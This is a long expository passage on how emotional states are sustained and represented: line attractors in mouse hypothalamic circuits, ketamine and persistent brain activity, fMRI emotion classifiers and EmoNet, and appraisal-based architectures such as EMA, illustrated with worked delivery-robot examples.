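If a model fitted to neural recordings contains a line attractor, the recorded neurons might sustain the activity themselves, or they might only relay a slow signal from elsewhere in the brain. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* by stimulating chosen neurons directly. The equipment requires the mouse's head to be fixed in place, which prevents it from fighting, so they used mice that were watching other mice fight. Many of the same neurons are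 active during watching, and the researchers found a similar line attractor.

They fitted the model while each mouse watched other mice fight, removed the fighting mice, and then used light to stimulate five neurons at a time. When they chose neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension, each two-second pulse moved activity further along the line, up to the third pulse. The pulses were 20 seconds apart, and activity did not return to its starting level between them, so their effects added up much like the leaky integrator's values of 1, 1.82 and 2.49. A simple leaky integrator with a time constant of 100 seconds would have kept rising after the third pulse, so the real line appears to have an end.

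Stimulating five neurons from a faster dimension pushed activity off the line, and it soon returned to about where it had been. The same thing happened after the researchers had moved activity further along the line, so the network could return to more than one resting point. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons had neither effect. These results are strong evidence that the network itself can store a graded signal.

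These results are much weaker evidence that the signal makes a mouse aggressive. The stimulation caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the head-fixed mice, but they had no target and were unable to attack. In other experiments, increasingly strong stimulation of the whole population made freely moving mice sniff, then mount, then attack, but that stimulation also activates neurons outside the slow dimension. A more direct test would shift neural activity along the line in a freely moving mouse and measure whether it attacks sooner.

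### What makes the activity last

When Vinograd and colleagues stimulated a single slow-dimension neuron, other neurons of the same kind often became active too. About 36% of the pairs they tested had a clear connection by this measure. Mutual excitation of this sort can lengthen a time constant. Suppose activity would normally fade with a time constant τ₀, and the neurons replace a fraction w of what they lose by exciting one another. The time constant of the network is then

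τ = τ₀/(1 − w)

Ordinary fast connections make this difficult. If τ₀ is 0.1 seconds, a network time constant of 100 seconds requires w = 0.999. A drop to 0.998 halves the time constant to 50 seconds, and anything above 1 makes activity grow out of control. If τ₀ is 20 seconds, w need only be 0.8, and a small error in w has little effect on the time constant. In more realistic simulations by Vinograd and colleagues, networks with only fast connections could not reproduce the measured time constants, but networks with chemical signals that lasted about 20 seconds could.

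Neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release as signals, act slowly enough to fill this role. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing to disrupt the receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin in the aggression neurons of adult mice. The line attractor disappeared, although overall activity fell only slightly and the neurons still distinguished males from females. The mice also attacked less. According to Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain*, they still fought, but with less vigour. This is stronger evidence than the stimulation experiment that the attractor affects behaviour, but losing two kinds of receptor could also have weakened aggression in other ways.

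Hormones can switch a line attractor on and off. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 15 female mice during mating, in a related group of neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus. The slowest dimension of the activity had an average time constant of 111 seconds, compared with 24.5 seconds for the next slowest. Activity along it rose with each contact from the male and stayed up during the pauses, and higher values went with greater receptivity. When the researchers briefly inhibited neurons in the region in three mice, the activity left the line and then returned to it. The line attractor depended on hormones and was present only in the receptive part of the females' reproductive cycle.

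Hunger also changes the dynamics of the aggression attractor. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* describes experiments in which moderately hungry male mice entered the attractor sooner, left it more slowly and attacked more quickly than well-fed mice. In starving mice, the attractor vanished. This flexibility would help an animal because a fight is only sometimes worth the energy.

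All of these attractor experiments come from the laboratory of David Anderson, and they were partly designed to explain his four properties of emotional states. A later review, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), proposes that line attractors may encode the intensity and duration of such states. But with a time constant of 100 seconds, only about 5% of the signal would remain after five minutes and practically none after an hour, so it could not explain why the woman jumps at a slamming door an hour later.

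Other mechanisms must therefore exist, and studies of simpler animals show some of their variety. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (Chiu, Robie and colleagues, 2025) reports that stimulating certain neurons in fruit flies triggered aggression that lasted for minutes, although those neurons did not stay active. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* reports that nematode worms speed up and keep fleeing after a shock, and that neuropeptides shorten this response, so neuropeptides can evidently shorten some states as well as prolong others.

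### Ketamine and the puff of air

Mice cannot report whether a lasting state is unpleasant, so Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, gave both people and mice mild puffs of air to the eye, like those used in eye examinations. Each puff caused a fast reflex blink, then a slower, partial closing of the eye. People described the puffs as unpleasant. In mice, the slow closure built up over a series of puffs and faded gradually after the last one, and the mice temporarily sought rewards less. The slow response therefore had the persistence, scalability and generalisation of an emotional state, which the blink lacked.

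The researchers tried to remove the slow response with ketamine, an anaesthetic that at lower doses causes dissociation, a sense of detachment from oneself and one's surroundings. Four volunteers who had all taken ketamine before received it on one visit and salt water on another. On ketamine, they still blinked and were aware of the puffs, but the slow closure shrank and the puffs largely stopped bothering them.

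Kauvar and colleagues recorded brain activity in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recruited 27 people, gave the puffs to 16 and analysed the neural responses of seven. Each puff produced a rapid response across much of the brain, followed by slower, longer-lasting changes. Neither a spontaneous blink nor the sound of a puff aimed elsewhere produced this pattern. In the analysis that compared the two species directly, ketamine temporarily reduced the persistent activity but not the fast activity.

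In recordings from many thousands of neurons in mice, neurons in the midbrain and parts of the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, tended to respond quickly and briefly. Responses in frontal and limbic regions lasted longer. Ketamine did not slow the initial rise, but it shortened the decay. The researchers then built a model much like the leaky integrator, with one time constant for the fast broadcast and another for the persistent activity. Shortening only the persistent time constant reproduced the effect of ketamine, but changing the strength of the input or the speed of the broadcast did not. If puffs came every five seconds, a time constant of 20 seconds would leave 78% of the signal at the next puff, while one of 1 second would leave less than 1%, so nothing would build up.

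The human evidence is limited, partly by how the researchers chose the participants. Of the 16 people with electrodes who received puffs, the researchers excluded two who had received ketamine as a rapid dose and seven whose slow eye closure did not both shrink on ketamine and recover afterwards. This was a reasonable way to find brain activity that changes along with the response, but the remaining seven people cannot show how often ketamine has this effect. The four volunteers were not supposed to know which infusion they were getting, but dissociation is hard to miss, so their expectations may have influenced their reports. The separation between fast and slow activity was also imperfect, since in another analysis of the human recordings, ketamine weakened some fast activity in limbic and attention networks.

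A larger problem is that ketamine has many effects. Michigan Public (2025) reports Lisa Feldman Barrett's objection that the lasting brain state could be consciousness or focus rather than an emotion, since ketamine interferes with all of them. One of the study's experiments supports this objection. In mice, an emotionally neutral tone produced shorter persistent activity than a puff did, but ketamine shortened that activity too. In both species, ketamine also made spontaneous activity decay faster, without any puff or tone. Sedation or pain relief alone is a less likely explanation, because in mice neither the sedative diazepam nor the painkiller buprenorphine separated the slow closure from the blink.

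Kauvar and colleagues have good evidence that persistent activity accompanies the unpleasantness and disappears with it, but they have not shown that this activity is specific to emotion. Emotional states, working memory and attention may all depend on a general ability of the brain to sustain activity.

### Threat in the human brain

Some human emotional states do not look like slow movement along a single line. In *Human brain dynamics and spatiotemporal trajectories during threat processing*, Misra and Pessoa (2026) fitted a switching linear model to fMRI recordings of 85 brain regions in 92 people. Participants watched two circles drift around a screen and received an unpleasant shock whenever the circles touched. The circles often nearly touched and then moved apart.

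The model divided brain activity into six recurring states, five of which matched particular moments in the experiment. One appeared around the shocks, for example, and another during near misses. Without outside input, activity in each state would have settled towards a single fixed pattern. This rarely happened, because the movement of the circles kept pushing activity towards or away from the state's typical pattern and into the next state. The same model worked on a second experiment, in which people steered a cartoon rabbit away from a devil that could give them a shock. The near-miss state appeared during the chase, and a calmer state appeared around when they reached safety.

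A system with a single resting pattern can still have an approximate line attractor. Neurons A and B also settle at a single point, where both are at zero, and they form an approximate line attractor only because their total decays much more slowly than their difference. Misra and Pessoa tested whether each state was stable, which does not show whether activity decayed especially slowly along one direction. Their findings do show how much a state can depend on continuing input. For example, fear of a dog that is still circling may need little storage, because the dog's presence keeps renewing it.

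### Persistence in a machine

A programmer could write a leaky integrator, a number that slowly fades, in a few lines of code. If a robot multiplies the number by 0.82 every 20 seconds, the time constant is about 100 seconds. Neurons lose activity quickly and need special arrangements to keep it, but a computer can store a number indefinitely, so an engineer has to make the robot's alarm fade or the robot would never calm down.

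The mouse experiments suggest further requirements. The number needs an upper limit, as the real attractor appears to have. Many kinds of threat should raise it, but irrelevant inputs should disturb it only briefly. Its time constant should change with the machine's circumstances, so that a robot low on power, like a starving mouse, would not stay ready for a fight it lacked the energy for. Different values should favour different actions, as they seem to when a mouse goes from sniffing to attacking.

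Some artificial networks develop a line attractor without anyone designing one. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) examines recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry their activity forward from each word to the next. After training to judge whether a review was positive or negative, four types of network had all developed an approximate line attractor, and positive and negative words moved their activity in opposite directions along it. This activity had persistence and graded intensity, but the networks used it only to classify someone else's opinion. The finding does not establish whether large language models hold persistent states.

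## Does each emotion have its own pattern in the human brain?

Switching on one group of neurons makes a mouse attack, but no region of the human brain seems to serve only one emotion. Still, a computer program can use a brain scan to guess, with better-than-chance accuracy, which of several emotions a person is experiencing. Basic emotion theorists and constructionists disagree about what that success means.

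### The search for emotion centres

The most popular proposals assigned fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, anger to the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness to the anterior cingulate cortex. *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012) tested these proposals with a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many published brain-imaging studies from 1990 to 2007. In these studies, people felt anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness, or perceived one of these emotions in someone else.

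A fear centre would have to be active in every instance of fear and in no other emotion. The researchers looked for brain regions where studies of one emotion reported activity more often than studies of the others. They found several, including the left amygdala when people perceived fear in others. But every region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. The amygdala, for instance, was often active when people felt disgust. According to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, the amygdala is neither necessary nor sufficient for the experience of fear. S.M.'s panic when she inhaled carbon dioxide supports the claim that it is not necessary.

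Lindquist and colleagues accept that mammals have specific circuits for freezing, startle and attack, but deny that these are emotion circuits, because a frightened rat may freeze, flee or attack, and each action has its own circuit. They ask which of these circuits is the fear network. A basic emotion theorist could answer that some other small group of neurons selects among the actions, much as activity in the mouse hypothalamus seems to favour sniffing, mounting or attacking depending on how strong the activity is. Such a small group would be hard to see in a scanner, as Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge.

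A meta-analysis of this kind can also miss patterns that span several regions. Suppose fear raises activity by 4 units in region P and 6 in region Q, while anger raises it by 6 in P and 4 in Q. Studies of either emotion would report peaks in both regions, so the meta-analysis would find no difference, even though comparing the two regions would tell the emotions apart. Lindquist and colleagues say they did not test for such combinations. They also say a widely distributed combination would fit their theory, as long as the brain assembles it for the occasion rather than inheriting it as a fixed network. Finding a pattern for fear would therefore not be enough to refute their theory.

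### Training a classifier

*Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* accepts that the brain probably has no anger "module" but suggests that anger could still have a signature spread over many areas. Researchers look for such signatures with pattern classification, in which a program learns to label brain scans by emotion.

In an experiment at Aalto University in Finland, 25 women listened to short stories and imagined the events happening to them. Each story was meant to provoke one of 14 emotions or a neutral state. One of the fear stories, for example, had a gunshot in a dark car park. Each scan from the imagining period gave one number for each of about 16,000 voxels of grey matter. The researchers kept the roughly 41% of voxels whose activity differed between emotions, and a classifier learned a weight for each voxel and each emotion. Given a new scan, it computed a weighted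 sum for each emotion and chose the best match.

With thousands of weights, a classifier can memorise the scans it learns from, so researchers have to test it on scans it has not seen. The Finnish team trained a separate classifier for each woman on seven of her eight scanning runs and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each run had been the test. Guessing among 15 labels would be right 6.7% of the time. To see how well a classifier could do by luck, the team also shuffled the labels and retrained it 1,000 times, and 95% of the shuffled results fell below 8.4%. With the correct labels, accuracy was 17%. It was above chance for 12 of the 14 emotions, all except shame and longing.

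The study's design weakens this as evidence about emotional states. The researchers played every story in two runs, so the training scans always included the story used in the test, and they showed the name of the emotion before each story. The classifier might have learned to recognise the story or the emotion concept rather than the emotional state.

A harder test is to train a classifier on one way of provoking emotions and test it on another. Saarimäki (2016) did this with short films and mental imagery in *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions*. Classifiers for disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, anger and surprise worked across both methods and across people. Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar used films and instrumental music to provoke contentment, amusement, surprise, fear, anger, sadness and a neutral state. Their classifiers also worked across both methods and on new people, according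 to *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain* (Kragel, Knodt and colleagues, 2016). Instrumental music has no plot or pictures, so the classifiers must have relied on something more general than the content of the films.

How well a classifier can decode an emotion still depends heavily on how the emotion was induced. Ding, Muncy and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Space Organization of Fifteen Emotional States Decoded from Task fMRI Data*, scanned 115 people and trained classifiers on 15 states. Accuracy was 37.2% for film clips and 16.0% for written scenarios, compared with 6.7% by chance. An expanded study with 136 people, *Representational Similarity and Pattern Classification of Fifteen Emotional States*, also found the written scenarios harder to decode, even though people reliably reported feeling the intended emotions with both methods. Films may produce stronger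 or more uniform states, and their sights and sounds could also help a classifier.

### Success without a shared pattern

Constructionists accept that classifiers reach these accuracies but dispute that this shows each emotion has its own pattern in the brain. Barrett (2017) compares a classifier's pattern to the average American family, which has 3.14 people although no real family does. The pattern is a statistical summary, and it may not appear in full in any single instance of fear.

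Imagine six voxels that are either active (1) or not (0):

| Instance | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a charging dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear during turbulence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear before surgery | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose instances of anger vary in the same way across D, E and F. A classifier that adds A, B and C and subtracts D, E and F gets +2 for every instance of fear and −2 for every instance of anger, so it is always right. But no instance of fear activates all of A, B and C, and no voxel is active in every instance of either emotion. A classifier trained on the dog and the turbulence would also correctly classify the fear before surgery, since B was active in one of those two instances and C in the other.

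Barrett is right that high accuracy doesn't prove that every instance of an emotion shares a pattern. But fear in this example isn't random, because it uses only A, B and C, and a basic emotion theorist could call that set the signature. Real brains must have some similar regularity, or classifiers would fail on new people. Researchers still disagree about how much all instances of fear must share to count as having one signature, and whether what they share is inherited or learned.

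Constructionists also argue that the patterns change from study to study. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* reports that published patterns for a given emotion, such as fear, have been inconsistent. This would be a serious problem for the idea that each emotion has a fixed signature, but the inconsistency comes partly from the classifiers. If two voxels carry the same information, one classifier may rely on the first and another on the second. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* adds that what a classifier learns can vary even from one scanning run to the next. Two different maps of fear are therefore weak evidence that fear itself differed. Applying one laboratory's classifier, unchanged, to another laboratory's scans would be more informative.

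More direct comparisons of individuals do find large differences. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* tested eight predictions of the rival theories on scans of people experiencing emotions such as anger, sadness and happiness, and concluded that most of the activity is either idiosyncratic or common to all the emotions. *Pattern classification based on the amygdala does not predict an individual's response to emotional stimuli* used a separate classifier for each of 112 people. Emotional pictures often produce a robust average response in the amygdala across a group, but activity patterns there poorly predicted how an individual responded to negative, neutral and positive pictures. Together with the accuracies above, these findings suggest that a modest part of the activity depends on the emotion and a larger part on the person and the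 situation.

### Categories or dimensions

Fear and anger are both usually unpleasant and high in arousal, so they would be hard to tell apart in brain activity if the brain represented only valence and arousal, and easy if it represented each as a separate category. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) compared these two kinds of description in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional*, using fMRI responses to 2,185 short videos that other people had already rated. They could predict dozens of emotions from the activity, and emotion categories predicted brain responses better than broad dimensions such as valence did. The responses also tended to form clusters that matched the categories.

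Their choice of videos may have favoured this result, because videos selected as typical examples of an emotion are likely to form neater clusters than experiences in an ordinary week. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* explains that the researchers started with a list of 34 emotions, searched the internet for videos to provoke each one, and asked viewers to choose from the same list. It also reports an objection from Barrett and colleagues that the original statistical method favoured finding the categories the researchers had started with.

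Other comparisons favour more than two dimensions, though less decisively. Ding and colleagues' classifier tended to confuse emotions that people had rated as similar across all 15 categories (r = −0.29 between the number of errors and the distance between two emotions). The correlation with distance in valence and arousal was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −0.18), but the difference between the two correlations is small. The expanded study's formal model comparison favoured categories over valence and arousal. Kragel and LaBar found that a combination of categories and dimensions described their data best.

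The brain may have both a two-dimensional code for emotion and a richer one. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* reports that this frontal region represents emotions by their position on a map of valence and arousal, in a regular format like the one the brain uses for physical space. Because the study concerned judgements about emotional stimuli, it is better evidence about emotion concepts than about emotional states. The brain could use a simple map for thinking about fear and a much more complicated pattern for feeling it.

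### Predicting brain activity with EmoNet

A classifier predicts an emotion from brain activity, whereas an encoding model predicts the activity of each voxel from a description of what the person is seeing. That description can come from an artificial neural network such as EmoNet, which Kragel's group published in 2019. The group made EmoNet by further training AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, to sort scenes into 20 emotion categories. According to *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, the group found that activity in the visual cortex distinguished 11 categories of emotional video better than activity elsewhere in the cortex did. EmoNet's category outputs also predicted people's ratings of valence and arousal.

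Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, used EmoNet to predict amygdala activity in 20 people who had watched the film *500 Days of Summer* in a scanner. They gave every fifth frame to EmoNet and recorded the activity of the 4,096 units in its second-to-last layer. They delayed and smoothed these values to match the slow change in blood oxygen, then fitted weights that predicted each voxel's activity from the units. They compared the predictions with scans left out of the fitting.

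The average correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.046 in the amygdala, 0.073 in the inferotemporal cortex, which helps recognise objects, and 0.217 in the early visual cortex. All three were reliably above zero, but a correlation of 0.046 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation, and 0.217 for about 5%. These correlations may be slightly too high, because the researchers divided the scans at random, which can put a test scan within seconds of a training scan from the same scene. EmoNet was not given the dialogue or music, and Jang and Kragel note that the film may not have evoked much acute fear.

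The researchers next gave the fitted models two standard sets of emotional photographs. The predicted amygdala response was higher for more pleasant pictures overall, but among unpleasant pictures it was higher for the more unpleasant ones. A strong response could therefore indicate either a very pleasant or a very unpleasant picture. The visual cortex model tracked both valence and arousal more strongly than the amygdala model did.

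Jang and Kragel also generated artificial images designed to activate particular parts of the amygdala. A classifier could tell most of the types of image apart, with 71.7% accuracy across six groups (chance was about 22%). They tested the images only on their own encoding models, not on people in a scanner, so it isn't known whether the images would activate the intended parts of a real amygdala.

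### Emotions or the sights that accompany them

Frightening films are often dark, and happy ones bright. *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging* points out that if joy rises and falls with a film's brightness, the activity researchers attribute to joy may partly be a response to the brightness. The same problem affects EmoNet, which learned from pictures. In Jang and Kragel's test with photographs, fine visual detail predicted the amygdala model's response about as consistently as valence did.

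Training a network on emotion categories does not guarantee that its features represent emotion. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects* reports that units selective for emotional pictures appear even in networks trained only to recognise objects. One plausible reason is that snakes, wounds and babies look different from one another and tend to provoke different emotions. A network can use that link between appearance and emotion without having anything that functions as an emotional state. If the network's features predict activity in the visual cortex, the simplest explanation is that the network and the cortex are processing the same visual information.

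That explanation doesn't account for all the findings. In the meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues, activity in the visual cortex was more likely during unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, and the use of pictures did not fully explain this. Horikawa and colleagues found emotion-related activity in transmodal regions, which combine information from several senses.

The best way to rule out sights as the explanation is to test the classifiers when people have nothing to watch. Kragel, Knodt and colleagues did this by applying the film-and-music classifiers to people resting in a scanner. In 499 people, evidence for fear was highest near the start and fell over time, as expected if they were getting used to the scanner. The classifiers labelled slightly more scans as sad in people with more symptoms of depression. In a separate group of 21 people, the researchers sometimes interrupted the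 rest to ask how they felt. The classifier's label for the preceding ten seconds agreed with the answer 27.9% of the time, against 21.5% by chance. Chance was higher than one in seven because some states, such as neutral, were much more common than others. The classifiers therefore detect something about how people feel even when there is nothing to see, but an advantage of about six percentage points leaves most of their success with films unexplained.

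### Three designs for a machine

To give a robot emotional states, an engineer could build a separate unit for each emotion, represent each state as a position on scales such as valence and arousal, or have the robot assemble each state afresh from what the situation provides.

If an artificial mind has a separate unit for each emotion, an engineer can easily inspect each one and turn fear down without touching anger. The meta-analysis gives no biological reason to isolate these units from the rest of the machine, since the human brain regions involved in one emotion are also involved in others and in memory, attention and perception. The successful classifiers are compatible with a looser design, in which "fear" is a label for a family of patterns across shared components.

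Valence and arousal take little computation and are useful for deciding how urgently to act and whether to approach, but they are probably too coarse on their own. A robot whose path is blocked and a robot under a falling shelf could both be in a bad, highly aroused state, but the first should push and the second should move away. EmoNet suggests that it is more practical to build a richer set of categories first, because a program can calculate valence from the categories but cannot recover them from valence.

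The third design best fits the differences between people and situations. A robot's fear of falling might involve its balance sensors and motors, while its fear of running out of power might involve its battery and its map of charging points. As in the six-voxel example, a simple readout could label both as fear although they had little in common. But the engineer would have no single number to check or adjust, and would have to test the robot in many kinds of situations to find out what its fear does.

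The engineer cannot learn from these brain scans which variable should control the robot's behaviour. None of the human experiments tested whether changing a pattern also changes the person's feelings or actions. Researchers have done this kind of test in mice by changing the activity of neurons.

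## How do rule-based architectures compute emotions?

Many designers have turned a psychological theory of emotion into rules that a program can follow, rather than working from brain scans, which don't show what should trigger a robot's fear or what the fear should change.

### Interruptions and side effects

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs, unlike people, pursued a single goal and had no emotions. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, answered with a theory of human thinking that allowed for both emotion and multiple goals.

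In Simon's theory, a mind can deal with only a few things in any tenth of a second, so it has to take its goals in turn. It can usually work through them in a queue, moving on when it has achieved a goal, done well enough, or run out of time or ideas. But a queue fails when something cannot wait. A delivery robot that added "avoid the forklift" to the end of its list would crash before it reached that item. A mind therefore also needs a process that constantly checks for urgent needs and can interrupt the current task. Simon identified emotion with this interrupt mechanism. Sudden events, bodily needs and worrying memories can all trigger it.

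The theory predicts that emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but rarely needs to once skilled. The theory also explains how emotion can do harm. If an alarm keeps sounding, it interrupts the response it triggered, and behaviour becomes disorganised.

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, traced emotions to interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, it can disturb processes started by other motives. A robot with many motives would have such disturbances even if its designer hadn't planned them, much as a computer running too many programs can slow down although nobody programmed it to. Sloman agreed, in reply to an online message of January 1990, that emotions may emerge from the behaviours a system needs to survive.

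Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group Simon's account and Sloman and Croucher's with theories that treat emotion as a disturbance among competing goals, but the two accounts lead to different designs. Simon treats emotion as a mechanism with a function, which an engineer could build, test and in principle remove. Sloman and Croucher treat it as the result of other parts interfering with one another, so there is no separate part to remove.

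### From evaluations to named emotions

Unlike either of those accounts, appraisal theory explains why a blocked path should make a robot angry rather than afraid, because it derives each emotion from how an agent evaluates an event. Most early programs used the version that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988, usually called the OCC model.

OCC sorts emotions by what a person is evaluating. People judge events against their goals, which produces joy, distress, hope and fear. They judge actions against their standards, which produces pride or shame about their own actions and admiration or reproach for other people's. They judge objects against their tastes, which produces love and hate. Some emotions combine two judgements. If a careless worker leaves a trolley in the delivery robot's way, the delay is a bad event and leaving the trolley is a blameworthy act,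 and together they produce anger.

Each of these definitions is almost an if–then rule, but the rules need inputs. Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner, an early program based on OCC, relied on further rules to supply them, such as one stating that a football goal is good for supporters of the team that scored. A designer would have to write new such rules for every new setting.

### EMA

Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella tried to avoid this problem by having a program compute its appraisals from its own plans. Their model, EMA ("Emotion and Adaptation"), runs on the Soar architecture. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) describes how the model works.

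The program first builds a causal model of past events, its current situation and possible future events. The model links actions to the outcomes they would cause or prevent. Each outcome has a probability, and outcomes that matter to the program also have a value.

EMA then appraises every outcome that matters. It checks how desirable, likely and expected the outcome is, who caused it, whether the agent can change it and whether it might change by itself. These checks are quick and run all at once. The results determine an emotion label:

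| Appraisal of an outcome | Label |
|---|---|
| Unexpected | Surprise |
| Desirable but not certain | Hope |
| Desirable and certain | Joy |
| Undesirable but not certain | Fear |
| Undesirable and certain | Sadness |
| Undesirable, caused by someone else, and at least partly controllable | Anger |
| Undesirable for someone else and caused by the agent | Guilt |

In EMA, one event can produce several emotions. Of the emotions the agent is currently thinking about, the strongest determines how it copes. If the agent has some control over the outcome, EMA gives priority to acting, planning or looking for more information. If it has little control, EMA changes the agent's own beliefs, desires or intentions. For example, the agent may lower its estimate of a danger, care less about a goal or give the goal up. Any of these changes alters the causal picture, which EMA immediately appraises again.

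### A delivery robot's hope and fear

Suppose a robot values a delivery at 10. The only route it knows is a corridor that has a 30% chance of being blocked, and nothing else can go wrong. In *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, Gratch and Marsella explain how EMA calculates the probabilities and values it uses to compute hope and fear.

Hope is the value of an outcome multiplied by the probability that the plan will achieve it, so the robot's hope is 10 × 0.7 = 7. Fear is the value of what is threatened multiplied by the probability of the threat. Getting through the corridor has no value in itself, but EMA assigns it the value that the robot would lose by failing. With no other route, the robot would lose the full 10, so its fear is 10 × 0.3 = 3. EMA keeps the good and bad prospects separate, rather than merging them into one expected value as a conventional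 decision program would, so that an agent can be hopeful and afraid about the same goal.

The robot now sees a trolley ahead and raises its estimate of the chance of a blockage to 50%. Hope falls to 5 and fear rises to 5. EMA breaks such ties with mood, which it calculates by adding all the agent's current emotions of each kind. Mood slightly strengthens any emotion that matches it, so a robot with several other fears would act on its fear.

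Next the robot looks for another route and finds a lift that would get it there 60% of the time if the corridor were blocked. Its chance of success is now 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8, so hope is 8. If the robot can't get through the corridor, the expected loss is now only 40% of the delivery's value, or 4, so fear is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

If there were no lift, the robot could still reduce its fear by convincing itself that the risk is lower or by deciding that the delivery matters less. The last two rows of the table show the effects of these changes.

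| Stage | Value of delivery | Believed chance of blockage | Chance that a detour works | Hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 30% | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Trolley appears | 10 | 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot finds the lift | 10 | 50% | 60% | 8 | 2 |
| No lift, wishful thinking | 10 | 40% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| No lift, caring less | 6 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Wishful thinking makes the robot more hopeful without moving the trolley. Gratch and Marsella included it because they wanted to model people, who cope this way. An engineer who only wanted reliable deliveries would probably leave it out.

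### A pigeon in the laboratory

While Marsella and Gratch were filming two actors for another study, a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, one actor seemed surprised and then afraid, raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, and finally looked concerned for it.

EMA went through a similar sequence. An unexpected sound produced surprise. The program then inferred that the bird might attack, and because the bird was too close to hit, low control produced fear and a retreat. The retreat made room to swing the umbrella, so control rose and fear turned into anger. The threat ended when the bird got caught in the other actor's hair. EMA responded to the bird's injury with more anger, whereas the real actor seemed sympathetic.

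The match is weak evidence for EMA, because Marsella and Gratch chose the facts, preferences and time delays they gave the program and wrote a special rule to make it infer the attack. The example is more useful for showing how EMA differs from Klaus Scherer's theory, in which people make their appraisals in a fixed order. In EMA, an emotion arrives late only because the information it depends on arrives late. Marsella and Gratch admit that either theory could be adjusted to fit almost any single sequence.

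### Emotion in Soar

In *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) argue that appraisals come in a partly fixed order because different steps of an agent's cycle involve different appraisals. Their Soar agent repeatedly perceives a change, encodes it, attends to one thing, comprehends it, and then chooses and carries out a response. To choose what to attend to, it must first assess how sudden each change is and how relevant it is to the agent's goals. Comprehending an event includes checking whether it matches what the agent predicted, who caused it and how much control the agent has. When the agent chooses an action, it also predicts the result and estimates how likely that result is, then uses the estimate in the next cycle.

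The agent needs all of this information to act, and its emotion consists of the same values. Marinier and colleagues call the emotional response a by-product of the system's normal operation, which is closer to Sloman and Croucher's view than to Simon's.

Their formula for the intensity of an emotion is

I = [(1 − OP)(1 − DE) + OP × DE] × A

OP is how probable the agent thought its predicted outcome was, and DE is how far the actual event differed from the prediction. Both run from 0 to 1. A is the average of the other numerical appraisals, such as suddenness and relevance. The factor in square brackets measures surprise. If the delivery robot predicts success with a probability of 0.7 and succeeds, DE is 0 and the factor is 0.3. If it fails, DE is 1 and the factor is 0.7. Success therefore produces a weaker emotion than failure, other things being equal. In EMA, by contrast, once a success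 worth 10 is certain, it produces a joy of 10, however likely it seemed beforehand.

Marinier and colleagues demonstrate the model on a task in which the agent presses a button when a light comes on. The agent is sure that the light will come on, and when it does, the agent's joy has an intensity of 1. As soon as the agent checks the event against its prediction, the intensity drops to 0, because the event was not a surprise.

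The emotion can also help the agent learn. In a separate maze experiment, Marinier and Laird used the agent's feelings as an intrinsic reward, one the agent generates for itself. Agents with this reward learned the maze faster than an agent without it.

### Testing the formulas on people

EMA and formulas based on surprise make different predictions when good news arrives gradually. Suppose the robot's chance of success rises from 50% to 80% and then to 90%. Under EMA's rule, hope rises from 5 to 8 to 9. A formula based on surprise uses the change in probability instead, so hope is 10 × 0.3 = 3 after the first improvement and 10 × 0.1 = 1 after the second.

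*Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* (Gratch, Marsella, Wang and colleagues, 2009) compared such formulas using the board game Battleship, in which players try to sink each other's hidden ships. Players believed that up to $10 depended on the result. Their opponent secretly worked for the researchers, watched the board through a hidden camera and controlled who won. The analysis covered 101 players, who rated their emotions and their chance of winning at the start, middle and end of the game.

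Multiplying value by probability fitted the ratings best. It accounted for 93% of the variation in hope, 92% in fear, 83% in sadness and 80% in joy. Adding value and probability did worse for every emotion, and accounted for only 30% of the variation in fear. Formulas based on the change in probability did worse than guessing the average rating.

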